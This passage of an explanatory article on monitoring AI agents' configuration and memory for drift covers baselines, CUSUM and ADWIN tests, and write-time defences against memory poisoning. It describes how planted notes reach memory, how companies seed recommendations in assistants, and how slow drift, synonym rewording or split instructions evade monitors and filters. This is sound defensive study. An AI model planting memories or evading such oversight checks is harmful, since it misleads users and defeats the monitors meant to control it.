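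*KYA* (2026) describes a working version of the exact-match check. The system normalises and fingerprints 18 fields that affect an agent's policy, including the system prompt, tools, model and access level. It keeps every past snapshot, and when a fingerprint changes it shows an operator which fields differ. It also records how much human oversight each call received and flags an agent whose stated oversight setting doesn't match that record. In Ruth's case, that might catch a configuration that still specified human approval while messages were going out without it. The system does not cover changes in the provider's model, in the tools' environment or in the documents an agent retrieves.

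*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) stores an agent's tools, autonomy, memory settings and approvals as structured fields so that software can compare versions. In its experiment, the comparison found every risky change that the fields could represent. This was nearly guaranteed, since comparing two values shows whether they are equal. It is harder to tell how much real drift falls outside the fields. Of Ruth's six changes, the comparison is most likely to miss the reworded line in AGENTS.md and the note in MEMORY.md.

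Personal agents have less protection. In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) compared OpenClaw and similar agents with ordinary computer systems and found that the agents' Markdown memory files, configuration and audit logs all lack integrity checks and access control. This finding applies to the general design, but some products have partial protections, such as OpenClaw's permission rules for particular file paths.

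Plain files are easy to compare because any program that compares text can read them. But the audit log that should explain a difference is as easy to alter as the file that changed. To trust either one, the owner needs to copy both, along with the baseline, to a place the agent can't write to.

### Where the analogy with servers fails

Reconciliation works only if someone can specify the correct state. Ruth can specify that her agent may read one mailbox, but not what it should know about her pupils by July. A check on memory can show her that a note changed, but not whether the new version is true. A match with the baseline doesn't show that a note is true either, because the baseline may be out of date.

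Automatic restoration would then erase what the agent had learned. Engineers have the same problem with servers. Yang and colleagues interviewed staff at a major cloud provider, who described making valid changes outside Terraform to fix an outage quickly, test performance settings or turn on extra logging. If nobody copies such a change into the configuration, Terraform reverses it on the next run. A strict loop would also delete the startup script that one of Bau Lab's agents wrote after a restart, and the agent would break at the next restart.

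Restoring one file can also make it inconsistent with others. Wang, Zhao and colleagues found that 29% of the commits that revised a skill also changed the agent's configuration, such as CLAUDE.md. Much of this is due to the size of those commits, but a difference remained among commits of similar size in the same project: 23.0% of those that revised a skill also changed the configuration, compared with 18.5% of those that touched no skill. If the loop restores the old CLAUDE.md but keeps the new skill, the agent may have conflicting instructions.

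After a correction restores the baseline, the agent may make the same change again. Argo CD's documentation describes applications that stop matching their intended configuration immediately after a successful correction, because another program keeps altering the same item. Similarly, an agent that finds a line missing from its instructions every morning could keep adding it back. After the second or third time, it makes more sense for the loop to stop removing the line and ask the owner what the agent is trying to fix.

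Even a permission check depends on a sound baseline. Kim and Spafford advised administrators to build theirs from a fresh installation, but most found this too inconvenient and used a machine they believed was clean. At one site, the "safe baseline" was the first machine the intruders had attacked. An owner who takes the first snapshot of an agent after months of use runs a similar risk, because the snapshot includes any drift that has already happened. Starting from a new installation and adding back only the wanted changes takes longer, but the owner has to decide whether to keep each one.

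Later updates to the baseline can do the same damage. For several months, Kim and Spafford resisted adding an easy way to update Tripwire's database because they feared it would make administrators careless. But administrators considered updating one of the program's most important features, because files kept changing for legitimate reasons. Repeated alerts from a pinned baseline add to the pressure to update it. With a nightly check, Ruth's first change alone would trigger more than 30 alerts by the end of week 6, and the quickest way to stop them is to approve whatever state the agent is in.

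Automating baseline updates would remove even the brief attention a person gives when making them. Yang and colleagues built NSync, a system that reads a cloud provider's activity logs and updates the Terraform configuration to match changes made elsewhere. Across 372 test cases, it produced a correct update on the first attempt 80% of the time. This could save a lot of work when an engineer made the change on purpose. Applied to an agent, however, even an accurate update would record an edit as approved when nobody had reviewed it.

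Suppose Ruth loses patience in week 3 and accepts the agent's current state as her new baseline. She means to approve the morning schedule, but she also approves the agent's access to her whole personal inbox. In week 6, the comparison lists the missing prompt and the looser instruction but not the inbox access, which is now part of the baseline. Tripwire's interactive update mode reduces this risk by letting users approve each changed file separately, so Ruth could accept the schedule and leave the inbox access flagged. She could also keep the original baseline and compare the agent with both, so the inbox access would still appear in week 6.

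## How can statistics pick out a slow trend?

An operator can record a number each day and test whether it is moving away from its usual range. This works even though an agent's memory and daily activity, unlike the mailbox access Ruth could check, have no declared correct value to compare against. The tests are old, well understood and easy to run. It is much harder to find a number that rises with danger, and to keep the usual range from drifting along with the agent.

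### Turning the state into numbers

| Daily reading | How to obtain it | A harmless reason for it to rise |
|---|---|---|
| Live grants and connected tools | Count the entries in the settings | A new project |
| Memory writes | Count the notes added or changed since yesterday's snapshot | A busy week |
| Share of memory rewritten | Compare the notes with last week's snapshot | A scheduled tidy-up |
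| Distance in meaning from the baseline | Compare text embeddings, described below | A new subject |

Grants hardly need statistics, because a comparison with the baseline already shows each new one. Statistical tests are more useful for readings that normally fluctuate, such as the number of memory writes. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) argues for monitoring deployed systems this way, by reducing each interaction to a score and testing the sequence of scores for a lasting change. The paper includes no experiment. It also points out that a model update, a changed document collection or different users can shift the scores, so an alarm doesn't identify the cause.

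### Distance in meaning

An embedding model converts a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which can be treated as an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Texts on similar subjects get arrows that point in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures how close two arrows are in direction, and equals 1 when they point the same way.

*Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* uses this to define drift in its untested framework, Stability and Safety-Governed Memory (SSGM):

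δ(M_T, K_true) = 1 − sim(E(M_T), E(K_true))

M_T is the memory after T updates, E is the embedding model and sim is cosine similarity. K_true is an idealised record of the truth, which the untouched log of raw observations can approximate. To measure departure from the approved baseline, an operator could replace K_true with the approved memory.

A text's meaning can reverse even when the measured distance is small. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence saying that extra funding "may be available" for grants. Changing this to "may very well be available" gave a similarity of 0.96, while negating one of the sentences gave 0.98. By the formula above, the near-paraphrase drifted by 0.04 and the reversal by only 0.02.

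This is one pair of sentences and one embedding model, but the weakness is well known. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes it to similarity scores that mainly reflect topic, and "Ask Ruth before sending" and "Do not ask Ruth before sending" have the same topic. If an operator embeds a whole memory file at once, a single altered line probably has even less effect, because the rest of the file is unchanged. But a page of harmless notes about a summer concert could change the score a lot.

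Better embeddings help with negation. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports significant gains on negation tests after further training on contrasting sentences, with little loss elsewhere. But many dangerous edits contain no negation. Replacing one email address with another could send Ruth's invoices to a stranger, even though the two notes would be nearly identical in meaning. *DriftGuard* (2026) makes the broader point that the features of memories' text can't show which ones would change what the agent does. A rising distance is therefore a reason to look at what is new in the notes, but a flat distance is only weak evidence that they are safe.

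### Adding up small excesses

The simplest test for a change in a measurement sets a limit, usually three standard deviations from the normal mean, and raises an alarm when a single reading crosses it. A slow trend can stay within that limit for a long time because the test checks each day's reading separately.

The cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, keeps a running total instead. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954, and *The state of cumulative sum sequential changepoint testing 70 years after Page* (2024) reviews the work that followed. If x(t) is today's reading and m is the normal mean, the total is

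S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − m − k)

The total starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it reaches a threshold h. Each day, the test subtracts the allowance k from the reading's excess over m. On ordinary days the reading is below m + k, so the total shrinks, but the "max" keeps it from going below zero, where it would offset later excesses. When readings stay slightly above m + k, the excesses add up.

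The allowance also determines which size of shift the test is best at detecting. For bell-shaped noise, x − m − k is proportional to the evidence that today's reading came from a process with mean m + 2k rather than m. To catch a rise of 0.02 quickly, an operator would therefore set k to half that, 0.01.

In an invented example, an agent's daily distance score normally has a mean m of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.02. The operator sets k = 0.01 (half a standard deviation) and h = 0.10 (five standard deviations). These are the defaults in SigmaXL's *CUSUM ARL*, a calculator for designing these charts. From day 1, the score rises by 0.002 a day. The example leaves out random noise to keep the arithmetic simple.

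| Day | Score x | x − m − k | Running total S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.110 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.112 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 0.120 | 0.010 | 0.030 |
| 14 | 0.128 | 0.018 | 0.090 |
| 15 | 0.130 | 0.020 | 0.110 (alarm) |

The total passes h on day 15, when the score is only one and a half standard deviations above normal. The limit for single readings is 0.10 + 3 × 0.02 = 0.16, which the score reaches on day 30.

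Leaving out the noise exaggerates this advantage. With independent random variation of 0.02, about half of all such series would have at least one reading over 0.16 by day 19 by chance. The running total would still usually detect the drift first, but by days rather than weeks. This is consistent with SAS's *XCHART Statement*, which recommends cumulative sums for detecting shifts of 0.5 to 2 standard deviations. A single-reading limit is enough for a larger jump.

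### A baseline that follows the drift

The example keeps m at 0.10. An operator might prefer to compare each reading with the average of the previous seven days, so that the test adapts as the agent takes on new work. If the score rises by the same 0.002 a day, that average settles 4 × 0.002 = 0.008 below the current reading, because it is centred four days back. Subtracting the allowance of 0.010 leaves −0.002 each day, so the total stays at zero and the drift never sets off an alarm, however far it goes.

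A longer window helps only with faster drift. A trailing mean over w days lags by (w + 1)/2 days, so with a 30-day window the example does cause an alarm, on day 17. But a score that rises by 0.0006 a day has a gap of 15.5 × 0.0006 = 0.0093, again below k. That score would reach 0.32 after a year, more than three times normal, without causing an alarm. Measured against the fixed mean, the same rise causes an alarm on day 35.

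Comparing the score with a fixed mean limits how far it can move undetected. A trailing mean limits only the speed of that movement, so it misses the gradual drift the operator is trying to catch.

However, fixed baselines have a serious drawback because they can flag normal learning as drift. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) demonstrates this in a simulation where five agents with memory questioned each other about 50 facts, 10 of which changed over time. The agents had to keep learning, because those that didn't replace old answers soon fell to about 20% accuracy on the changing facts. A control chart tracked the group's answers as a single number derived from embeddings. When its alarm limits were set from steps 100 to 300, the chart raised repeated alarms afterwards, although the agents were only learning. It raised few alarms when the limits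 were instead recalculated from the previous 200 steps.

The team then made one agent hostile, so that it answered a growing share of questions with a planted phrase, up to 75%. When the share rose over 10 steps, the moving chart raised several alarms in a row. When it rose over 800 steps, the limits moved with it, and the readings stayed mostly inside them. The other agents also ended up less accurate after the slow attack than after the fast one. In 100 repetitions of each attack, using a substitute for the language model that needed less computation, the widest limits barely distinguished the slow attack from no attack.

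Helm and colleagues also prove that enough hostile agents, if they move slowly enough, can shift such a group by any amount up to a ceiling while keeping the chance of an alarm as close to normal as they like. The proof assumes independent readings, which the simulation didn't produce. A cumulative sum has the same weakness if its mean comes from recent data, for the reason given in the worked example, though an attacker might need a different schedule to evade it. The researchers suggest running both kinds of chart together, which could leave fewer schedules that evade both.

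They conjecture that no monitor can both tolerate all legitimate learning and catch every adversary. That seems plausible for a monitor that sees only the readings, but an owner often knows more. If Dana asks her newsletter agent to start handling customer orders in May, she knows why its memory has filled with order numbers. She can approve a new mean from that date, reset the running total to zero and keep the old mean for comparison. Instead of moving every night, the baseline then moves only when a person has a reason to move it.

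As with a baseline of files, the new mean is only as sound as the weeks it comes from. A fixed mean also leaves some room for an attacker who knows the settings. In the example, the attacker could hold the score at 0.109 indefinitely without adding to the total. How much harm they could do this way depends on the measure, and with embedding distances it could be a lot.

### Adaptive windows and two-sample tests

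ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, chooses the length of its window from the data. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it so that the user wouldn't have to guess how quickly change happens. It keeps a window of recent readings and tries different ways of splitting it into an older part and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a calculated threshold, it reports a change and discards the older readings. While nothing changes, the window grows. For readings between 0 and 1, the basic threshold is

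ε = √( ln(4n/α) / 2r ), where 1/r = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

Here n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two parts, n is their total, and α controls false alarms. The guarantee holds for any readings in that range, however noisy, so the threshold is very conservative for a score that stays near 0.10. If the window begins when the drift does and α is 0.05, the rising score in the worked example would first trigger an alarm around day 270, after passing 0.6. The paper also gives a tighter threshold that uses the measured variance, but detection would still take about six months.

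ADWIN has also missed drift in ordinary machine-learning data. In one phase of *When to Retrain* (2026), it did not trigger in any of 27 set-ups with gradual drift. In *AdaptLSTM* (2026), a study of forecasting demand on cloud computers, it did not trigger in any of four drift scenarios. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) describes ADWIN as effective for both sudden and gradual change. That may hold with thousands of readings and large shifts, but one reading a day from one agent is a much harder case. ADWIN also discards its old readings after each detection, so an operator who wants to measure total drift still needs the original baseline.

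Two-sample tests compare two batches of data, such as the notes an agent wrote in its approved first month and those from last month. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, developed one that suits embeddings, based on a quantity called the maximum mean discrepancy. It can be calculated from similarities between pairs of items:

MMD² = (average similarity within batch A) + (average within batch B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

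If both batches come from the same source, a note should resemble notes in the other batch about as much as notes in its own, and the result should be near zero. With a suitable similarity function, the test can detect a change in the mix or spread of notes even when their average stays the same. For example, an agent that used to write mostly about bookings might now write equally about bookings and payments. For a single number such as note length, the older Kolmogorov–Smirnov test similarly compares the two batches by finding the largest gap between their cumulative distributions.

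If the operator keeps the first batch as a fixed baseline, the baseline won't shift as the agent drifts. But the test can't detect changes that the embeddings don't capture, so it too could miss a reversed rule. Its usual error rates also assume independent samples, and twenty notes about the same cancelled lesson are not independent.

### False alarms and small samples

A test that works well for one agent can produce too many false alarms for an operator who runs fifty. According to SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)*, limits at three standard deviations cause one false alarm in about 370 readings. Fifty agents with ten measures each, checked once a day, produce 500 readings a day, so the operator would average more than one false alarm a day with nothing wrong.

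The cumulative sum with the settings above does slightly better. A standard approximation gives one false alarm in about 940 readings, or one every two days for the fifty agents. Raising h from 0.10 to 0.16 reduces this to one in about 19,000 readings, or one every five or six weeks. In the worked example, the alarm would then come on day 18 instead of day 15, but the delay is worth accepting because people stop reading alerts that are too often false.

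These rates assume that readings are independent and follow a bell curve. An agent's readings tend to be related, because a busy week raises the number of memory writes for days in a row, along with several other measures. False alarms would therefore probably be more frequent in practice. An operator can check by replaying the test on clean series, recorded when nothing was wrong, but the check requires many of them. Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, calculates that if 12 clean series produce no false alarm, the true rate could still be as high as 22%. By the same formula, it takes 59 clean series with no false alarm to show that the rate is below 5%.

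Small samples limit detection as well. Suppose an agent normally asks its owner before 80% of outgoing messages, and the operator checks the share over the last 20 messages. Şenol derives the smallest drop d that such a check can reliably catch:

d ≥ (z₁₋α σ₀ + z_β σ₁) / √N

N is the number of yes-or-no outcomes, and σ₀ and σ₁ are their standard deviations before and after the drop. The z values come from the normal distribution and depend on the accepted false-alarm rate α (5% in the table) and the desired chance of detection β (80%). The right-hand column spreads the same 5% over 67 successive checks, because each extra check is another chance of a false alarm.

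| Series pooled, 20 outcomes each | Smallest drop, one check | Smallest drop, 67 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.38 |
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 18 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

With one agent and repeated checks, the share of messages the agent asks about would have to fall from 80% to about 42% before the operator could count on noticing. Ruth has only one agent, so she can't pool data across agents. For operators who can, pooling helps if all the agents drift together, as they might after a shared model update, but it hides a drop in just one. If one agent out of 18 drops by 0.5, the average moves by less than 0.03, which is smaller than every figure in the table.

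### Tests on language models and agents

There is very little evidence from working agents. Helm and colleagues used simulated agents with a simple question-and-answer memory, and they calculated their chart using later data that a live monitor wouldn't have. Şenol tested five detectors, including CUSUM and ADWIN, on conversations of 100 turns, which are closer to a long session than to months of stored memory. *Many Steps into One* (2026) uses the cumulative sum to decide when to retire an individual agent memory, which is a narrower task than tracking the agent's whole state.

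In Şenol's main experiment, three older or mid-sized models kept track of quantities such as a budget or warehouse stock. When the models worked from the full conversation, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within about 20 turns, even where the questions never got harder. Accuracy collapsed before the detectors had a normal period to learn from, including in the conversations meant to define normal. When tracking accuracy, most detector set-ups had no threshold that kept false alarms to 5%. With the other measures, the detectors caught at most 11% of the scheduled changes in difficulty within 33 turns.

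GPT-4o-mini's accuracy dropped from 0.61 to 0.08 over the conversation, while its stability, the similarity between repeated answers to the same question, rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model had come to give the same wrong account of the stock or the budget each time, so an operator who watched for falling stability would have seen a slight improvement.

Şenol also ran conversations that gave the models a correct summary of the current state at each turn, which prevented the collapse and left only the scheduled changes. The planned version of CUSUM caught 6 of 18 changes with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. It missed so many partly because it averaged 20 turns and then ignored the first 20 averages, so it couldn't raise an alarm before turn 40. A version without that delay, which Şenol added after seeing the results, caught 14 of 18 with Llama and 15 of 18 with Gemma. But it raised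 false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanging conversations with Llama, and it needed the right answer at every turn, which an operator rarely has. The best substitute that didn't need answers, a score for whether the model's reasoning contradicted itself, caught 5 of 18 with Llama and 8 of 18 with Gemma, usually later.

*Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) presents its tool as a detector of "persona drift" in coding agents such as Claude Code. Persona drift here means that an agent forgets the user's constraints or repeats mistakes the user has already flagged. The tool embeds each user prompt and compares it with 25 sentences describing good working habits and 35 describing bad ones. The score is the prompt's average similarity to the three closest good sentences minus its average similarity to the three closest bad ones, with some sentences weighted more than others. If the score is low, the tool adds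 a warning to what the agent reads.

Wang measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad prompt scores worse than a randomly chosen good one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On 100 invented prompts, the AUC was 0.51 when the comparison sentences were maxims such as "simplicity over cleverness", and 0.79 after Wang rewrote them as concrete first-person actions. It later reached 0.92, but the last improvement came from adding sentences based on test prompts the detector had got wrong, so 0.92 doesn't show how well the detector would do on new prompts. Wang reports 0.83 on prompts from real sessions in the paper's abstract, but writes in the evaluation section that those results are still to come.

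Even a reliable figure wouldn't show whether the detector catches drift in an agent's persistent state. The detector scores each user prompt separately and doesn't examine the agent's memory, its actions or any trend. User feedback can also change the comparison sentences, since a prompt that caused a false alarm becomes a new example of good behaviour. A check on test prompts and a tamper-evident log guard against careless changes, but the detector's baseline can still shift.

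Wang also tested whether the warnings improved behaviour by running 20 bad prompts on each of six models, with a seventh model as judge. The average score rose from 0.830 to 0.840, a change well within what chance could produce. Of the four kinds of behaviour tested, only resistance to inventing past agreements improved significantly, from 0.800 to 0.871. With four tests, one result of that strength could easily be luck, and it would not pass a standard correction for multiple tests. The models got slightly worse at refusing destructive commands, though this too could be chance. Wang suggests the warning may have made such commands more prominent by quoting them.

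## Can a harmful memory be recognised when it is written?

Statistical tests need a series of readings, so the notes that cause an alarm may have influenced the agent for weeks before it is raised. A write-time check examines each note before the agent stores it, and can reject the note or limit what it may influence. Most research on these checks concerns memory poisoning, where an outsider plants the note on purpose. The checks stop many notes that are visibly harmful on their own, but do worse when the harm depends on other notes or later events.

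### How outside text becomes memory

Agents read web pages, emails and tool results written by strangers, and some of that text ends up in memory. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe four routes into memory, which they call write channels.

| Write channel | What starts the write | What determines the content |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | Text telling the agent to remember something | The text itself |
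| Standing policy | Anything the agent reads, if its system prompt tells it to save useful information | The model's judgement of what is useful |
| Compaction | A full context window or the end of a session | The model's summary of the session |
| Experience to procedure | A finished task that looks worth repeating | The model's judgement of which steps to save as a skill |

Only the first channel requires text that looks like a command. In the other three, the model selects what to keep, and the note may not mention the web page it came from. These three routines also accidentally drop conditions from benign notes.

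Dash and colleagues tested OpenClaw and Hermes on 3,240 cases of planted content, with both agents running the model GPT-OSS-120B.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Planted content reached memory | 34.25% | 66.67% |
| Stored content then affected a later session | 17.40% | 64.70% |

The chance that planted content both reaches memory and has an effect later is about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes. These figures come from multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results.

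The researchers conclude that agents which write and retrieve memory more freely are easier to poison. Hermes has a looser policy on what to save, condenses its memory at only 2,200 characters, and puts stored memory into the system prompt at the start of every session. The researchers say OpenClaw retrieves notes only when the agent calls a search tool, but that describes its older logs better than MEMORY.md, which private sessions load at the start. The explanation is plausible, but the two agents differ in many ways, so comparing them can't establish which difference matters most. Other models might also behave differently.

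*MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) compared five memory systems over long series of tasks and found all five vulnerable, to very different degrees. It also describes how a planted note can spread. An agent follows the note and records what it did, which creates a second entry with the same content. Deleting the original would leave the copy in place.

### Recommendations planted by companies

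The best-documented case outside a laboratory involves marketing. Microsoft (2026) examined links to AI assistants in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 distinct prompts from 31 companies designed to plant a recommendation in the assistant's memory. Many were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. Clicking one opened the reader's own assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and remember the company as a trusted source. All the companies were real businesses, and several of the prompts promoted health or financial sites.

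Microsoft counted attempts and does not say how many assistants stored the recommendation. The effect varied by assistant and over time, and some behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's Copilot no longer worked. Microsoft advises users to review their saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. It tells security teams to search for links that point to assistants and contain words such as "remember" or "trusted source".

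These prompts used the explicit-instruction channel, so their wording makes them recognisable. Their origin is harder to detect because the text arrives in the box where the user types. An assistant that labelled each memory with its source might therefore record the recommendation as the user's own request.

### Checking what the text says

A content filter looks for suspicious wording. Dash and colleagues tested four prompt-injection filters on incoming text. The best, PromptArmor, uses a large language model to judge the text. It caught 84% of attacks that contained explicit signals such as commands, but only 42.5% of those that read like ordinary facts or records of past work. It wrongly flagged 1% of harmless text, while two of the other filters flagged about half.

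Training on examples of memory poisoning didn't solve the problem. The overall score of one filter, PIGuard, rose from 38% to 48%, but it also wrongly flagged 5.3% of harmless items, up from 0.3%. An adapted version of PromptArmor caught slightly fewer attacks than the original.

A filter cannot identify some harmful text from the wording alone. If a web page states a false company policy in the style of a real one, the filter would need access to the company's actual policy to identify the false one.

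Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom (2026), in *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, found a similar problem when they tested defences for stored conversation histories. Well-known pattern-matching defences flagged 35% to 50% of harmless sessions, while a design that separated text by its source flagged none. However, instructions reworded to remove their usual markers got past the team's gates 47.7% to 49.5% of the time, about as often as with no defence.

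### Scoring how unusual a note is

An anomaly score measures how far a note differs from normal ones, so it doesn't depend on a list of suspicious phrases. Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, bases such a score on how planted notes work. To have any effect, a planted note must come up when the user asks about a particular subject, so its embedding has to be close to the user's likely requests. MEMSAD therefore compares each candidate note with recent requests:

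score = ½ × (similarity to the closest request) + ½ × (average similarity to all of them)

It rejects the note if the score exceeds μ + 2σ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores of known harmless notes. For example, if harmless notes average 0.30 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the limit is 0.40.

Gowda proves that, for the closest-request part of the score, a small continuous shift in a note's embedding can't lower the score without making the agent less likely to retrieve the note. The proof doesn't cover swapping whole words, which is how people change notes. Replacing about four or five words per note with synonyms let 80% to 100% of planted notes through, and the agent retrieved them as often as before.

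Those percentages overstate the effect of rewording, because MEMSAD missed most of the original notes too. In the main test it caught 40% of the notes from one attack, 20% from a second and none from a third. It caught all the notes from the third attack when Gowda calibrated it with requests containing that attack's trigger phrase, but an operator wouldn't normally know the phrase in advance. For the second attack, rewording cut detection from 20% to zero. An extended version of MEMSAD that also examines spelling patterns caught 40% of those reworded notes.

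MEMSAD raised no false alarms on 1,000 invented harmless notes covering subjects from calendar events to configuration settings. Planted notes could be harder to detect when an agent has one narrow job. Nearly all of Ruth's requests to her booking agent are about lessons, as are nearly all the useful notes it writes, so a planted note about lessons might not stand out.

*Proof-of-Execution Memory* (2026) points out that an attacker can also evade anomaly scores by planting so many similar notes that they become the norm. Digital signatures don't prevent this, because a signed note, like a signed tool definition, can still be misleading. If an attacker takes over a plugin that is allowed to write to memory, the plugin's notes can look ordinary and carry valid signatures.

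### Limiting the influence of unvetted notes

Provenance is a record of where a note came from, who or what wrote it, and when. A memory system can use it to store a doubtful note but give it less influence. *MEMBRANE* (Choi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the memory of a safety guard, a program that decides which requests a model should refuse. That memory holds only examples of harmful and harmless requests, so it is much narrower than an agent's general notes.

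The guard ranks stored entries by similarity multiplied by a weight. In one test, the team wrote false entries directly into the store to make the guard refuse harmless requests.

| State of the guard's memory | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|
| No false entries | 10.8% |
| 20% poison rate, all entries at full weight | 32.1% |
| 20% poison rate, unvetted entries at weight 0.1 | 10.8% |

With the lower weight of 0.1, the false entries never appeared among the retrieved results. The paper's similarity scale runs from 0 to 1, and two unrelated texts score about 0.5. An unvetted entry that matches a request perfectly therefore scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1, less than a vetted entry on an unrelated subject. This weight effectively removes unvetted entries, including any honest ones, until somebody vets them.

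A memory also has to keep its provenance when a model rewrites it. Zhan and colleagues' tests showed how often a model's summary records a suggestion as the user's decision. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that each claim in a summary should have no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it. The system would keep the trust level in a separate field that the model writing the summary can't change.

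*SAFE-Mem* (2026) argues that giving a whole note a single trust label blocks useful information along with the rest. It instead labels each claim with what kind of question it settles, how much its source is allowed to establish, and to whom that applies. In Ruth's case, a parent's email could establish that their own child is free on Tuesdays, but not that every pupil's lesson should move to Tuesday.

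### Notes that are harmful only together or later

Suppose Ruth now works with an assistant teacher, and her agent saves two notes a month apart:

- "Send the weekly schedule, with pupils' home addresses, to everyone on the teachers list."
- "Add people who ask about teaching work to the teachers list."

The first note is reasonable while the list contains only Ruth and her assistant, who teaches in pupils' homes. The second is a tidy way to keep track of applicants. Together, they would lead the agent to send children's home addresses to any stranger who asks about a job. This could happen without an attacker, and neither note contains a false statement or a suspicious word.

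*MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured how well defences handle such cases. (A separate attack paper from 2026 has the same name.) Its 1,227 cases are divided into three levels. At the first level, a single note is obviously harmful. At the second, several plausible notes do harm when the agent retrieves them together. At the third, a note has no harmful effect until a particular situation arises. The table gives the share of cases in which the agent showed the behaviour that the planted notes were meant to cause, averaged over ten models.

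| Defence | Harmful on its face | Harmful in combination | Harmful in a later context |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% |
| Filter for unusual notes | 41.1% | 20.4% | 54.1% |
| A model judges each note when written | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% |
| Consistency check when written | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% |
| Several defences combined | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% |

The consistency check compares a new note with its source and a summary of existing memory. It cut harm from the openly harmful notes by about 90%, but harm from combinations by only 56% and from dormant notes by 64%. With each defence in the table, accuracy on clean tasks stayed within a percentage point of the undefended 94.4%.

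Gao and colleagues call this a structural blind spot, because the check can't take into account which notes the agent will later retrieve together or what situation will arise. The term is a little too strong for their results, since write-time checks still prevented more than half the harm at both of the harder levels. Compared with no defence, the model that judged each note did as well on dormant notes as on openly harmful ones. Some dormant notes may contain visible clues, though Ruth's do not. The note in the paper's example tells the agent to copy a monthly financial report to an outside address, which a careful judge could question.

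Combinations of planted notes did less damage than they might have because the agents retrieved only three notes per request. In 38.6% of the combination cases, the notes passed the defences but the agent never retrieved the whole set. When an agent did retrieve the whole set, harm followed 83.6% of the time. An agent that loads its entire memory file at the start of each session would always have the whole set in its context.

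A stricter check could compare each new note with the notes already stored, and might well catch Ruth's pair. With 500 stored notes, each new note requires 500 comparisons. If the harm depends on three notes, the check has to consider the new note with every pair of stored notes, which makes 124,750 combinations. Giovanny and colleagues found that content spread over individually harmless fragments set off none of their checks, and they recommend monitoring how the fragments combine over the whole history. The remaining option is to trace harm back to the notes after it happens.

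Notes can mislead an agent even when each one is valid. *MemForm* (2026), a study of how agents form memory from experience, finds that behaviour can become unreliable depending on which valid experiences the agent keeps and the order in which it processes them. Checking records one at a time can miss both problems. In short histories, reprocessing the experiences as a batch nearly eliminated the harm from ordering. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-5.4 wrote better lessons when it worked from all the solutions at once.

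### Separating memory by trust

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) argue in *ZoneClaw* that a system can let an agent remember outside claims without letting those claims guide its actions. They first showed how much an ordinary note can influence an agent by adding a writing convention to its memory that asked for a short section on risks and assumptions in its documents. The agent followed the convention in 14 of 30 office tasks, although none of the requests mentioned it.

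ZoneClaw divides an OpenClaw agent's memory into three zones:

- The policy zone holds rules written by the user, which the agent can't change.
- The trusted zone holds facts that may guide actions.
- The untrusted zone holds claims from outside, along with their sources.

One process reads outside content and records it in the untrusted zone but can't act on it. The processes that plan and carry out tasks can read only the policy and trusted zones. A gatekeeper compares each outside claim with the policy and trusted memory and decides whether to promote it to the trusted zone.

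In 480 trials with four models, attacks succeeded 372 times without the zones and 6 times with them. The agents with zones still completed the user's task in 458 trials. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the planted claim stayed in untrusted memory in 119 of 120 trials and the gatekeeper never promoted it, so the protection didn't depend on keeping the claim out of memory.

The design still requires a judgement about content, but makes it when a memory is promoted rather than when it is stored. When outside emails contained three harmless facts, such as a project's codename, the gatekeeper promoted all three in each of 30 trials. When an email contained a planted standing instruction, the gatekeeper promoted it in none of 30 trials. Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that the gatekeeper responds to what a claim would have the agent do. Without its access to trusted memory, the gatekeeper promoted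 planted claims in 46 of 60 trials, though the process that carries out tasks then refused to act on most of them.

The team also split a harmful instruction between two emails. The gatekeeper promoted neither half in any of 15 trials, because it requires separate support from trusted memory for each claim. This is encouraging, but with so few trials the true failure rate could still be as high as 18%.

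The zones may make the agent less useful. On 30 office tasks with no attack, its average score was 47.0% with the zones and 50.6% without them, and it met at least 80% of the requirements on 8 tasks with the zones and 10 without. The difference in average score isn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval runs from a loss of 10.7 points to a gain of 2.2, so a substantial loss is still possible. In a separate email test, the agent took 2.26 times as long with the zones and cost 1.74 times as much to run. The prototype enforces the zones through prompts and limits on each process's tools, without operating-system permissions, so the results don't show how well the zones would work if a process broke out of its role.

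Anthropic made a narrower change of the same kind in Claude Code version 2.1.50, which stopped putting user memories in the system prompt. It was responding to an attack described in *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface*, published by the software-security organisation OWASP. Cisco researchers had used a routine package installation to get hostile text into Claude Code's memory, and the text then influenced the system prompt in later sessions and other projects.

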